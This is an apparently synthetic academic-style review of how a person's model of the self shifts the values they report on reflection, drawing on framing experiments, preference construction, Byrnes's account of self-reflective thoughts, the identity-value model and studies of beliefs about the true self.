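# How a Person's Model of the Self Changes the Values They Report on Reflection

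## Reflective values, self-models and three ways to read a changed answer

When people reflect on what they care about, their answers can depend on how they picture themselves. A woman may put her parents first when she thinks of herself as a daughter, but her pension first when she thinks of herself as an individual with forty years still to live. Social psychologists, behavioural economists and philosophers have each studied parts of this dependence, mostly under separate names such as identity, framing and the true self. It matters because doctors who tell patients to think a decision over, and companies that train AI systems on people's judgements, treat the considered answers as a good guide to what people want.

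A *reported value* is what a person says they care about when asked in a given wording and setting. A *reflective value* is what a person endorses after thinking it over. A *considered preference* is a reflective value about a choice between options. A *self-model* is the picture a person uses, knowingly or not, of what they are: which desires count as theirs, which role they speak from, and how long they themselves last. A *frame* is the wording or setting of a question, which can vary while the facts stay the same.

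In an invented case, an adviser asks a woman to divide 100 units of savings between her own old age, her parents and charity, and gives her as long as she likes. She answers 70/20/10 when she thinks of herself as a lasting individual, 50/20/30 when she thinks of herself as someone who will change greatly over the years, and 40/50/10 when she thinks of herself as a daughter. Her income, her parents' health and the charity's work are the same each time. Which answer is her reflective value?

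Other things can change her numbers too. A mood has no content about what she is, so a bad morning might make her stingy towards everyone, however she pictured herself. A personality trait is a fact about how she tends to behave, and she can be wrong about it. Many stingy people think of themselves as generous. A wording effect needs no picture of the self, as when she gives more to a clinic that "saves 90 patients in 100" than to one that "loses 10". It is harder to separate the effects of wording and self-model in questions like "What would you give, as a daughter?", where the wording itself introduces a self-model. To attribute the change to the self-model there, an experimenter has to show that other wordings that introduce the same self-model have the same effect, and that equally leading wordings without it do not.

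Self-models can affect answers in several ways, and the way they do so affects how much researchers can conclude from a changed answer. The woman may already hold a theory about what she is, for instance that her seventy-year-old self will be half a stranger. Researchers can measure such a theory and compare it with what people give, but the people who hold it will also differ from others in age, religion and much else. The setting may also make one of her identities prominent, as when her mother phones just before the meeting or the adviser opens with questions about family. An experimenter can assign settings at random, and she may not notice their influence. Finally, she may be told to adopt a self-model, as in "answer as your authentic self". An experimenter can assign instructions at random just as easily, but she knows what the asker is after and may report what she thinks an authentic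 person would say.

A self-model could change the woman's answers considerably without changing her most general values. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a paper on how AI systems shape what people want, place identity in a separate layer between practical goals and abstract values. They cite research in which people hold standing commitments to act in line with who they think they are. On this view, the woman may value security and family in all three answers, and her identity at the time determines how much of each she chooses.

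### Preferences that people build when asked

Asking which answer is really hers assumes she had one before the adviser spoke. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often don't. When a choice is complex, important or unfamiliar, they build a preference on the spot from whatever considerations the question brings up. Slovic began with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The first umpire would treat a value like a body temperature, which people read with some error, but Slovic sided with the third.

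His main evidence was the preference reversal, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one version in a Las Vegas casino. Players saw a safe bet (an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips, otherwise lose 24) and a long shot (a 2 in 12 chance to win 79, otherwise lose 5). Both bets were worth nine chips on average, and players chose each about equally often. Players also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet asked more for the long shot. This is probably because people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust down too little, while people choosing between bets focus more on the odds.

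Economists tried to eliminate preference reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment to address thirteen possible flaws in the earlier work and still found reversals. Other researchers did eliminate them, in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Reversals also occur without gambles. In one study that Slovic describes, participants tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but then put a higher price on the computer; 41% reversed in this way. He suggests that choosing makes people think of reasons, and that the nobler reasons favour clean air. People may look for reasons that fit the person they think they are, which would link the result to self-models, but the study did not test that.

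The other standard example comes from medicine. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) gave patients, physicians and graduate students statistics on two treatments for lung cancer and asked which they would choose. Surgery kills some patients at once but leaves more alive after five years than radiation does. Some respondents read that 90 of 100 patients survive the operation, and others read that 10 of 100 die. Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* reports that 18% of those who read the survival figures favoured radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the mortality figures, and that the effect was no smaller among physicians.

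Part of that gap may come from readers misunderstanding the numbers. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the study with 150 students in Milan and got an even bigger effect: 81.3% chose surgery in the survival frame and 20.0% in the mortality frame. But students complained about the numbers. The mortality version gives running totals (10 dead, then 32, then 66), and some readers were adding them up, which makes 108 dead out of 100. In a second experiment, Macchi and Zulato wrote "22 more" and "34 more" instead, and 73.3% chose surgery in the survival frame and 71.1% in the mortality frame. So some respondents to the original problem probably misunderstood the treatments, and their values need not have changed. The same check applies to the savings. If thinking as a daughter reminds the woman that her father's pension is small, then her beliefs have changed, but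 her values may not have.

These experiments show that the way a question is asked can determine the answer. A self-model might do so too, though none of the experiments manipulated one. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) allowed for this possibility in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They defined a "decision frame" as the chooser's own conception of the options and outcomes, which they thought depended partly on the wording and partly on the chooser's norms, habits and personal characteristics.

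### Three readings

Suppose the woman moves from 70/20/10 to 40/50/10 when she thinks as a daughter. On one reading, she has a fixed value and the self-model distorts her report of it. She may say 50 because she feels a good daughter should, or her second answer may be the true one and her first a pose of independence. If this reading is correct, one of the answers is right, but we still don't know which.

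She might instead have cared about both things all along, with each picture of herself making her notice a different one. Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, defends some framing effects on these grounds. Macbeth can see the killing of his king as a matter of loyalty or of ambition, and each description brings out a reason he really has. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, reply that this confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. Their objection implies that the woman can like both security and looking after her parents, without conflict, and still have a single ranking of the possible ways to divide the savings once she weighs everything. If so, the second reading explains why her answer changed but does not show that she has two reflective values.

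Another possibility is that the self-model helps to create the value. In that case, she had no settled view on how much her parents' comfort should count against her own before the adviser asked, and thinking as a daughter gave her one. This applies Slovic's thesis to the self. He quotes with approval the advice that people who elicit values should work as architects, helping to build values, rather than as archaeologists uncovering existing ones.

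She may also have no view and give numbers only because somebody asked. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the human ratings used in AI training often contain them. When they dropped the least consistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Three different answers from one person may be only noise, so evidence about self-models has to come from groups or from many repeated answers.

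### What would tell the readings apart

Ghafouri and colleagues list some signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, survives rewording, predicts what the person does and fits with their related attitudes. Rewording is a poor test here, because a value that a person notices only under one model of the self would fail it but could still be genuine. Stability over time and behaviour are more useful tests. It is also more useful to check whether the person endorses the answer once they are told what influenced it, which is not on the list.

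| If the self-model... | Persistence | Behaviour at a cost | Endorsement once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| distorts the report | The shift ends when she stops thinking of herself that way | With real money she keeps to her fixed value | She disowns one of the answers |
| brings another real value into view | The shift fades, and comes back whenever the self-model does | She pays while she has that self-model in mind | She stands by both considerations |
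| helps to make the value | The shift lasts and affects later decisions | She pays, and goes on paying | She stands by the new answer, and may doubt that she had one before |

The best evidence on persistence concerns choices between jobs. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) had 28 students rate features such as salary and commute, choose between two imaginary offers, and rate the features again. At the point of decision, the ratings had shifted in favour of the chosen offer, but a week later they had returned to their starting levels. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift disappeared within about 15 minutes in three of the four groups. The shifts strengthened preferences the students already had rather than reversing them, and no real job was at stake. Still, the students chose with fair confidence, and the fading of the added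 strength counts against a lasting change in values. It is consistent with both a distorted report and a value built for the occasion and then dropped. Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when the matter is new to the person or when the person keeps returning to it, as a woman who visits her parents every Sunday does.

Real stakes help to distinguish a change in what she says from a change in what motivates her. If she was only saying what daughters say, she will probably not transfer the 50. But people also make mistakes with their own money, as the casino players did. In the 1981 experiments, Tversky and Kahneman found that 73% of respondents picked a pair of gambles that was plainly worse than another pair on offer. In a version with much smaller sums, where one respondent in ten would play for real, 60% still picked the worse pair. People also spend money on things they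 wish they did not want, as smokers do on cigarettes, so spending is direct evidence of motivation but only indirect evidence of reflective values.

Endorsement comes closest to the definition of a reflective value, and the results are mixed. In a well-known problem about a disease that will kill 600 people, 72% of respondents preferred a programme that saves 200 for certain to a gamble with the same average result. When the certain programme was described as one in which 400 die, only 22% preferred it. The effect has held up in later studies. FORRT's replication atlas record for *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* lists a successful 2014 replication with a medium-sized effect (d = 0.60, or six-tenths of a standard deviation). A separate FORRT record, for *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions in Gains and Losses*, lists a 2026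 study of 1,697 people in which framing effects of this kind persisted when the options were fully described. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) reports that people are puzzled when they see their two answers together. Even after rereading the problems, they want the safe option in one version and the gamble in the other, but they also want to be consistent.

Some people do revise their answers when shown that they conflict. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, showed them where their choices broke standard rules of consistency, and let them reconsider. On average, the revised choices fitted almost all the rules better. This suggests that reconsidering can help people whose answers conflict by mistake, although pointing out an inconsistency also hints that they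 ought to remove it. It helps less with the savings, because each of the woman's three divisions is coherent on its own, and no rule of consistency determines which one she should give up.

Suppose the adviser now explains how each picture of herself moved her numbers. She might reject the 50 as a product of guilt, or say that she had forgotten her parents and is glad of the reminder. She might also reread all three divisions and endorse them all. That would leave open which one is her reflective value, or whether she has one on this question.

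## How a picture of oneself can alter what one reports wanting

Suppose the woman with the savings does endorse all three divisions. To judge how much to trust her answers, we would need a better idea of how her picture of herself affects a statement like "I want to help my parents." Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence, proposes a mechanism in a series of essays on how people intuitively picture their own minds. He discusses wanting mainly in *The Active Self* (2024).

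### Thoughts that attract and thoughts that repel

In Byrnes's account, every thought has a *valence*, meaning that it attracts or repels the person thinking it. The mind holds on to attractive thoughts and looks for ways to make them come true, and it drops repellent ones. In one of his examples, someone thinks of driving to the beach and finds the idea attractive. The idea then reminds them of the traffic, which repels them, so they stay home.

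A self-reflective thought is one that includes the thinker. "Now solve for x" is a thought about algebra, while "here I am at my desk, solving for x" and "I'm bad at this" are self-reflective. Byrnes writes S(G) for the self-reflective version of a goal G. If G is a cigarette, S(G) is something like "me smoking". The two thoughts tend to bring each other to mind, but they can differ in valence because they lead to different further thoughts. Thinking of the cigarette may remind a smoker of the taste, while thinking of "me smoking" may remind him that he promised his daughter he would quit.

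Byrnes's main claim about reports is that people say "I want G" when S(G), the thought of themselves pursuing G, attracts them. If G attracts them but S(G) repels them, they talk about an urge or a craving. Psychologists call a desire *ego-syntonic* if the thought of oneself pursuing it also appeals, and *ego-dystonic* if that thought repels. The opposite mismatch is also possible. Someone may like the idea of himself taking an ice-cold shower and fully intend to step in, then find the water so unpleasant that he can't, but he will still say that he wanted to.

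Byrnes thinks people talk like this because most of them picture an agent in their heads, which he calls the "Active Self", that causes their deliberate thoughts and acts. When they notice themselves planning a bungee jump, they infer that the agent wants to jump. When they resolve not to scratch an itch and then scratch it, they infer that something outside the agent overpowered it. Byrnes argues that the brain contains no such agent. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, the last essay in the series, he suggests that hunger and the love of justice both depend on neurons in the hypothalamus, probably a centimetre or two apart.

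A simpler explanation is that vanity leads people to disown desires that make them look bad. Byrnes used to believe this, and he concedes that it mostly predicts the same behaviour. He now thinks people are drawing an honest inference from what they notice about their own planning. This fits better with the tired person who says "Screw being 'my best self'" and goes to bed, admitting a desire that makes them look bad. If vanity were the whole cause, people should admit to more of their urges as desires in an anonymous questionnaire, but if Byrnes is right, they would still disown them because the urges really do seem foreign to them.

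### The pillow and the cigarette

A man lying in bed complains that he wants to get up but the pillow is too soft. In Byrnes's analysis, he is attracted by two thoughts, "me getting up" and the feel of the pillow, and both come from his own brain. He attributes "me getting up" to himself because he appears in it, while the thought of the pillow has nobody in it and so seems like a force holding him down. Either thought can lead him to plan. "Me getting up" may lead him to promise himself a caffe mocha if he reaches the station early, and the thought of the pillow may lead him to look for reasons why five more minutes would be fine.

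The contest is not quite even, because many of the best plans involve managing one's own mind. To make the deal about the mocha, the man has to think about what will motivate him in ten minutes. This kind of planning keeps bringing self-reflective thoughts to mind, including S(G), and if he finds S(G) repellent, the plan starts to look bad to him.

Byrnes's other main example is a smoker who is trying to quit. The smoker wonders how to get a cigarette and thinks of driving to Jo's house, where the smell of smoke will help him overcome his resolution. But he can't think of that plan without thinking about the resolution, which brings up the thought of "me smoking". That thought repels him, so the plan seems bad, and he may stop looking for a cigarette.

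He could still carry out a quick plan without picturing himself. In another version, the cigarette is at the bottom of his father's bag. He takes everything out, gets the cigarette and puts everything back. This takes some foresight, yet afterwards he might say he did it "unthinkingly". Byrnes suggests that "unreflectively" would be more accurate.

Willpower works similarly on this account. The man in bed can force himself to keep "me getting up" in mind until it crowds out the thought of the pillow. He can't use the same method to stay in bed, because "me lying here all morning" doesn't appeal to him. But the method often fails. Byrnes guesses that this is because people innately dislike forcing their attention, though he doubts that anyone has run the experiment that would show it.

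If all this is right, people can spend months making elaborate plans for a goal G when they find S(G) attractive, but they make mostly quick and simple plans when S(G) repels them.

### What an interviewer would hear

Suppose an interviewer asks the smoker to take his time and say what he really wants. The question makes him think about himself wanting things, which brings "me smoking" to mind. The cigarette loses its appeal while he considers it, so he says that he wants to quit, and he means it. Byrnes compares this to a refrigerator light, which is on whenever anyone opens the door to check. When people examine their own wanting, they mostly find desires whose S(G) is appealing, because examining the other desires tends to stop them.

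The smoker's answer is, almost by definition, good evidence of his reflective value. It is also some evidence of what he will plan for over the next year, but poor evidence of what he will do at a party on Friday. To predict that, an interviewer would do better to ask what he did last Friday.

The smoker's answer may also depend on whose opinion he cares about. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes traces most endorsed desires to "Approval Reward", an innate drive that makes other people's approval pleasant even when we only imagine it. On his account, people endorse roughly the desires that would impress "our friends and idols" if they could read minds. He adds that reflection lets people plan how to act on these desires against their urges, sometimes with large effects on behaviour. So a long interview might strengthen the smoker's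 wish to quit as well as record it, by giving him time to plan.

A self-model could affect what a person reports wanting by determining whose approval comes to mind. The woman with the savings may imagine her mother hearing her answer when she thinks of herself as a daughter, and a prudent friend when she thinks of herself as an individual. But this extends a theory that is hard to test. Byrnes places the source of Approval Reward in small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, and says it is nearly impossible to measure anything about the human hypothalamus.

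### Strange self-models and ordinary motives

Byrnes uses several kinds of case to argue that people who picture themselves in very unusual ways mostly don't want very unusual things.

Hypnosis is one example. Byrnes's *Trance* uses the word "trance" for a range of states in which "you lose yourself", of which hypnosis is the best known. Hypnotised people may have an odd sense of where their actions come from, but Byrnes thinks they obey for much the same reason that anyone follows the instructions of a person they admire and trust.

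Another example is dissociative identity disorder, in which a person seems to have several selves, or "alters", that take turns. Byrnes relates the switches between alters to the way everyone's mood changes, whereas films show the alters fighting for control of the mind.

Some people who meditate a lot reach a state they call awakening, in which they no longer feel that they decide anything. Byrnes cites a 2020 report by Martin whose participants felt "as if life was simply unfolding" while they watched. Yet many of them were energetically writing books or pursuing tenure. Byrnes also discusses people who identify with a universal consciousness. They still enjoy being liked and admired, and they want others to like their ordinary selves.

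He thinks we treat the inner agent as the source of desires, so we expect removing the agent to remove the desires too. If desires come from the valence of thoughts, a person can stop believing in the agent and keep most of their desires.

Self-models still have some effect on motivation, which Byrnes says comes through associations between concepts. A man with dissociative identity disorder might make himself a promise as one alter and fail to keep it as another because he does not recall it. People absorbed in their work lose track of time, partly because they are not having thoughts about themselves that would remind them how long they have been sitting there. Awakened meditators feel less anxious, which Byrnes attributes to a broken link between thoughts about oneself and feelings in the body. These effects are much narrower than a wholesale change in what someone wants.

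A change in a person's self-model may alter what they report wanting more than what motivates them. For example, a meditator might say that nobody is deciding anything while still working towards tenure. The meditator's report has changed almost entirely, but the motivation behind the work has changed little, so an interviewer who took the report at face value would predict the wrong behaviour.

This argument does not apply directly to the savings, however. The meditators have changed their minds about whether there is an agent, whereas the woman never doubts that she is one. She thinks of herself as a daughter, and "me paying into my own pension" now reminds her of her mother's heating bill. Her associations have changed, and Byrnes allows self-models to affect motives through associations. His argument therefore gives more reason to discount the meditator's "nobody is deciding" than her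 50 for her parents.

The evidence for the limiting claim is also fairly weak. Byrnes supports it with argument and cases he selected, and he says he wrote the series quickly, aiming for the big picture. The meditators who pursue tenure may have been unusually driven to begin with, and nobody can tell how much drive they lost without measurements from before their awakening. Comparisons between people who do and do not believe in a lasting self provide more direct evidence.

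### Identity as one term in a sum

Berkman, Livingston and Kahn (2017), in *Finding the 'Self' in Self-Regulation*, propose the identity-value model, in which people are more likely to do what fits their identity because doing so has more value for them. They use "identity" to mean "a relatively stable mental representation of the self" (quoted in O'Leary, Uusberg and Gross, 2017, *Identity and Self-Control*), which includes core values, social identities, long-term goals and important past experiences.

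The model relies on a general theory of choice from Berkman, Hutcherson and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Control as Value-Based Choice*. They reject the old idea that self-control is a battle between reason and impulse. In their view, a dieter choosing between a salad and a burger makes the same kind of decision as anybody else. Each option has attributes such as pleasure, effort and social approval, and its subjective value (SV) is a weighted sum of them:

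SV = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + ...

Here each *a* is the amount of an attribute the option offers, and each *w* is the weight the person gives that attribute. The weights can vary with the person, the context and the time.

Suppose somebody at a party offers a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit. In this invented example, he gives pleasure a weight of 0.6 and health a weight of 0.3. Identity, meaning how well a choice fits his picture of himself as someone who is quitting, has no weight until something brings that picture to mind, and then it has a weight of 0.3.

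| | Smoke | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure (weight 0.6) | 9 | 2 |
| Health (weight 0.3) | 1 | 8 |
| Identity (weight 0 or 0.3) | 1 | 9 |
| Total without identity | 5.4 + 0.3 = 5.7 | 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6 |
| Total with identity | 5.7 + 0.3 = 6.0 | 3.6 + 2.7 = 6.3 |

He smokes if identity is left out of the scoring, but including it puts refusing slightly ahead, although the cigarette would give him as much pleasure as before. A different identity could favour smoking. If he saw himself as a rebel who does as he pleases, smoking might score 8 on identity and refusing 2, and smoking would come out ahead by 8.1 to 4.2.

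He might still smoke even though refusing leads by 6.3 to 6.0. In the theory, the value of each option builds up unevenly over a few moments until one reaches a threshold, so he might refuse one night and smoke the next with the same weights. Berkman, Hutcherson and colleagues think this also helps explain why temptation feels like a struggle between two selves, because attention moves back and forth between the options and each gains value while the person attends to it.

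O'Leary and colleagues welcome the identity-value model but say it leaves out some ways identity could work. They suggest that a high-level goal, such as being a healthy person, can strengthen the goal of eating healthily and weaken the goal of enjoying the taste. In the smoker's case, thinking of himself as someone who is quitting might raise the weight on health to 0.6 and lower the weight on pleasure to 0.4, with no separate term for identity. Refusing would then score 5.6 and smoking 4.2. He makes the same choice either way, but here pleasure actually matters less to him for the moment.

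Experiments support parts of this account. In *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations*, people chose foods as they normally would, with a health goal, or with a taste goal. Compared with normal choices, the health goal increased the influence of healthiness and reduced that of tastiness, while the taste goal reduced the influence of healthiness (all p ≤ 0.001). So the weight a person gives to each attribute can change within a single study. But the experimenters set the goals, and a person can have a goal of eating healthily without seeing themselves as a healthy person.

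The SAN Lab's *Research*, an overview from Berkman's laboratory, reports that people given even a minimal social identity made more choices that helped others and required some personal sacrifice. The laboratory also notes that thinking about the self and judging value involve heavily overlapping parts of the brain. This overlap is consistent with the model, but it would also exist if people simply tended to value things that concern them. To test the model more directly, the laboratory designed trials that vary how relevant healthy eating is to a person's sense of self, to see whether any change in diet comes through a change in subjective value.

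The model's flexibility is also a problem. Berkman, Hutcherson and colleagues admit that its many possible attributes and shifting weights make it hard to predict a choice in advance. After the party, researchers can always find a weight on identity that fits what the smoker did. They can test the model only if they measure that weight separately, before he chooses.

### Where the two accounts differ

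Both accounts predict that the smoker is more likely to refuse if something reminds him that he is quitting, and more likely to smoke if he has to decide in a hurry. On Byrnes's account, the thought "me smoking" has no time to come up when he hurries. On the weighted-sum account, concrete attributes like taste may build up value faster than abstract ones like identity.

Byrnes's account and the identity-value model differ more over plans. Byrnes gives S(G) a special role in planning that involves one's own mind. The smoker's picture of himself should therefore matter more when he is working out how to get round his resolution than when he is working out how to reach a cigarette on a high shelf, even if both take five minutes. In the identity-value model, identity adds the same amount to both plans if it is equally prominent and the plans fit it equally well. An experiment could compare the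 two kinds of task.

The two accounts also suggest different things about what people will report wanting. In the identity-value model, a reminder of identity changes behaviour by changing what the options are worth to the person, so what people say they want and what they will pay for it should change together. In Byrnes's account, what they say can change more than what they will pay, because a new picture of the self can turn an "urge" into something "I want" without much change in how strongly the thing attracts them. If people who had just thought about their identity described their desires very differently but paid about the same for what they desired, that would favour Byrnes's account. If they paid more as well, that would support the identity-value model, though Byrnes could explain a modest rise through associations.

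### The button that removes an urge

Another way to find out which desires a person endorses is to ask whether they would press a button that permanently removed a desire, with no side effects or other drawbacks. For example, we could ask the smoker whether he would press it to get rid of his urge to smoke.

Byrnes's account predicts that he would press the button if he stopped to think about what it does. The button would change his own mind, so considering it makes him think of "me smoking", which repels him. The woman with the savings would probably refuse to press a button that removed her wish to help her parents, even though it would leave her richer, because she likes the thought of herself helping them. She might gladly press one that removed only the guilt. A grieving widower might also refuse a button that removed his grief, because even though it hurts, he may not want to be someone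 who has stopped grieving.

In the weighted sum, pressing the button is another option. Suppose it scores 5 on pleasure (the smoker would have no cigarette but also no craving), 8 on health and 9 on identity. With a weight of 0.3 on identity, pressing scores 8.1 and smoking 6.0, so he presses. If he isn't thinking about identity, pressing scores 5.4 and smoking 5.7, so he doesn't press. But a question about removing one of his own desires would probably remind him of who he is trying to be. Both accounts then predict that he presses, so the question is more useful for sorting desires than for deciding between the theories.

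It also shares some of the weaknesses of an interview. Saying "I'd press it" commits a person to nothing, and people sometimes avoid the nearest real equivalent. A procrastinator who says he would love to lose the habit may avoid reading about cures for fear that one would work. The answer also still depends on the self-model. The smoker presses the button when he thinks of himself as someone who is quitting, but if he thinks of himself as a rebel, he may like the idea of himself smoking and may refuse.

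## The true self, the authentic self, and the self in the head or the heart

The smoker who wants to quit treats the desire to quit as his own and the desire to smoke as foreign to him. This fits a common belief that everyone has a *true self*, an inner core distinct from the full set of their traits and desires, which they can follow or betray. Sartre and Foucault both attacked the idea. Whether or not it is accurate, it helps people decide which of two conflicting desires is really theirs.

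### The man with two desires

People could use a simple rule to make that decision. One, which goes back to Aristotle, is that the true self lies in a person's considered judgements, so a desire they reject on reflection is not really theirs. Novelists and poets have often preferred the opposite rule, that the true self lies in the feelings that come out when a person stops reflecting.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested both rules in *Value Judgments and the True Self*. Some participants read about a man who strongly desired to sleep with other men but concluded on reflection that homosexuality was wrong. Others read about a man who felt a strong distaste for people who had gay sex but concluded on reflection that homosexuality was perfectly acceptable. The researchers then asked whether the man's belief was part of his true self. Anyone who places the true self in considered judgements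 should say yes about both men, and anyone who places it in feelings should say no about both.

In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014), participants' judgments followed their own moral views rather than either rule. Liberals tended to count the accepting belief as part of the man's true self but not the disapproving one, and conservatives did the reverse.

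The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) collected reactions to a similar real-life case that Knobe had written about, that of Mark Pierpont, a devotee of the "ex-gay" movement. Knobe suggested that people's view of the real Pierpont would depend on whether they thought a gay life was valuable. The writer Noah Millman guessed that Pierpont himself would instead see the real Pierpont as the one in conflict, because the desires and the repression both came from him. Byrnes makes the same point about the man in bed and his pillow. Millman's description of Pierpont may be the most accurate, but it would not have helped Pierpont decide how to live.

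### Good changes and bad changes

The other two studies in the 2014 paper were simpler. In the first, 130 participants read about people whose behavior had changed. For example, someone who used to mistreat ethnic minorities now treats them with respect, or the other way round. A few changes were morally neutral, such as coming to prefer a different kind of computer. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" made up of things learned from society, or from neither. They attributed good changes to the true self more often than bad ones. In the second study, 201 people rated changes that would please liberals (a sexist becomes an egalitarian) or conservatives (an atheist becomes religious). The participants' own politics only slightly affected which changes they attributed to the true self.

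Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which organises peer review of research plans, accepted theirs before they collected any data. The table gives the effect sizes from both papers. Partial eta squared (η²) is roughly the share of variation in people's answers associated with one factor, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. *d* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

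| Effect | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Good, bad and neutral changes, choice of true or surface self (η²) | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Good, bad and neutral changes, rating of true self (η²) | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Good against bad changes, choice (*d*) | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Good against bad changes, rating (*d*) | 0.56 | 1.24 |
| Participant's politics and direction of change (η²) | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Liberals: liberal against conservative changes (*d*) | 0.19 | 0.83 |
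| Conservatives: conservative against liberal changes (*d*) | 0.31 | 0.72 |

On average, participants in the replication attributed 2.72 of the four good changes they read about to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the four bad changes and 1.46 of the four neutral ones, which involved ordinary preferences like a taste for city life. Moral approval makes people more willing to call something part of a true self, but they don't equate the true self with what they approve of, since they still attributed more than half of the bad changes to it.

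The political effect grew the most. Liberals rated liberal changes 6.11 on a nine-point scale and conservative changes 4.89, while conservatives rated them 5.57 and 6.63. A difference in the political labels offered can't explain much of the growth. The original study made everyone choose between "liberal" and "conservative", whereas Lee and Feldman also offered "independent" and "other", which removed 171 people with weak or unusual political views from the comparison. But the effect was almost as large (0.34) on a seven-point political scale that included everyone. Replacing the original slider with a nine-point scale may also have contributed. Lee and Feldman had some trouble recalculating the original figures from the published statistics, so the first estimate may have been inaccurate. American politics may also have become more moralised by 2022, when they collected their data.

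They did not repeat the study of the man with two desires, because it involves religion, which they considered a sensitive and fast-changing topic in the United States. FORRT's record for the 2014 paper lists no other replication, so the best-known case in this literature still rests on the original experiment.

### Values a person would disown

Philosophers usually distinguish what people value from what they merely want. A frustrated parent may want to scream at her child, but she doesn't value screaming, because she disapproves of it when she thinks about it. On this view, people value roughly what they endorse on reflection.

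People don't always reserve the word "value" for what someone endorses on reflection. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe gave 54 students one of two stories about a man named Jim. In one story, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and acts on it. In the other, he believes he ought to favour his own race but sometimes feels a pull towards equality and acts on that. In both stories Jim wishes he could stop feeling the pull, so it is not one of his reflective values. Yet the students were more willing to say that he "actually values" equality than discrimination. Their average answers were 4.41 for equality and 6.63 for discrimination, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree).

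The students also thought that Jim's true self was drawn more to equality (4.07) than to discrimination (5.63), but their ratings of how strongly his feelings or his beliefs drew him didn't really differ between the stories. In a statistical analysis, the true-self ratings helped explain the gap in what they said he valued. This is weak evidence by itself, because a sample of 54 is small for this kind of analysis, and a student who had just said that Jim values equality may have adjusted the next answer to match.

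But the researchers found the same pattern with other concepts. In one experiment, 139 adults read about a hired killer or a robber who breaks a resolution. When he had resolved to quit but was swayed by the money, participants tended to call it weakness of will (5.73 out of 9). When he had resolved to carry on but gave in to the feeling that it was wrong, they mostly did not (2.74). The researchers also manipulated beliefs about the true self directly in another experiment, and they conclude that these beliefs cause the differences.

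So when someone says what Jim really values, their answer will partly reflect their own morals, and Jim might reject it after thinking it over.

### Misanthropes and people in other countries

*Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures* (De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people with a low opinion of humanity imagine a worse true self. In the study, 280 Americans read about a person's good or bad changes and answered questions measuring misanthropy, with items such as "If you do not watch yourself, people will take advantage of you". Some participants predicted whether the person would go back to their old ways. Others rated how true the new behaviour was to the deepest part of the person.

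The more misanthropic participants were, the more they expected reformed characters to relapse, but misanthropy made no detectable difference to their views of the true self. Even those who scored above 5 out of 7 on misanthropy thought that improvements were truer to the person (5.92 out of 9) than deteriorations were (4.10). Only 39 people scored that high, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A misanthrope can think that people are good deep down and still expect them to cheat, so a belief about someone's true self is a poor guide to how the believer expects that person to act.

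De Freitas and colleagues also compared the United States with Colombia, Singapore and Russia. After excluding people who failed an attention check, they had 102 to 204 participants in each country. Participants in all four countries credited the true self with good changes more than with bad or neutral ones, and the effects were similar in size (η² between 0.27 and 0.38 on the forced choice). Forty per cent of the Singapore sample failed the check. All three non-US samples came from universities, so the study provides little evidence about people without much education. Still, the results make it unlikely that only Americans hold this belief.

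### Asking people to answer as their authentic selves

All of these experiments concern judgements about other people. People judge themselves even more favourably. Lee and Feldman's participants rated the statement that their own true self is morally good at 82.8 out of 100, compared with 71.8 for the same statement about the average person's true self.

If people expect their true selves to be good, asking them to answer authentically might make their answers more moral. Kim, Christy and colleagues (2018), in *Following one's true self and the sacredness of cultural values*, tested this by asking how much money people would need to do twenty objectionable things, such as kicking a dog hard in the head. The acts covered harm, unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority and impurity. People answered on a scale from 1 (would do it for free) to 8 (never for any amount). In four studies,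 each participant answered every item several times, once as if they were "focused on trying to be authentic" and again under other instructions.

| Study | Participants | Authentic | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 students | 6.17 | Rational 5.91 |
| 2 | 167 students (156 analysed) | 6.54 | Trusting their gut 6.46, rational 6.33 |
| 3 | 220 online workers (213 analysed) | 5.93 | What they would realistically accept 5.76 |
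| 4 | 244 students, answering for a typical person | 6.13 | Rational 5.70, ordinary circumstances 5.45 |

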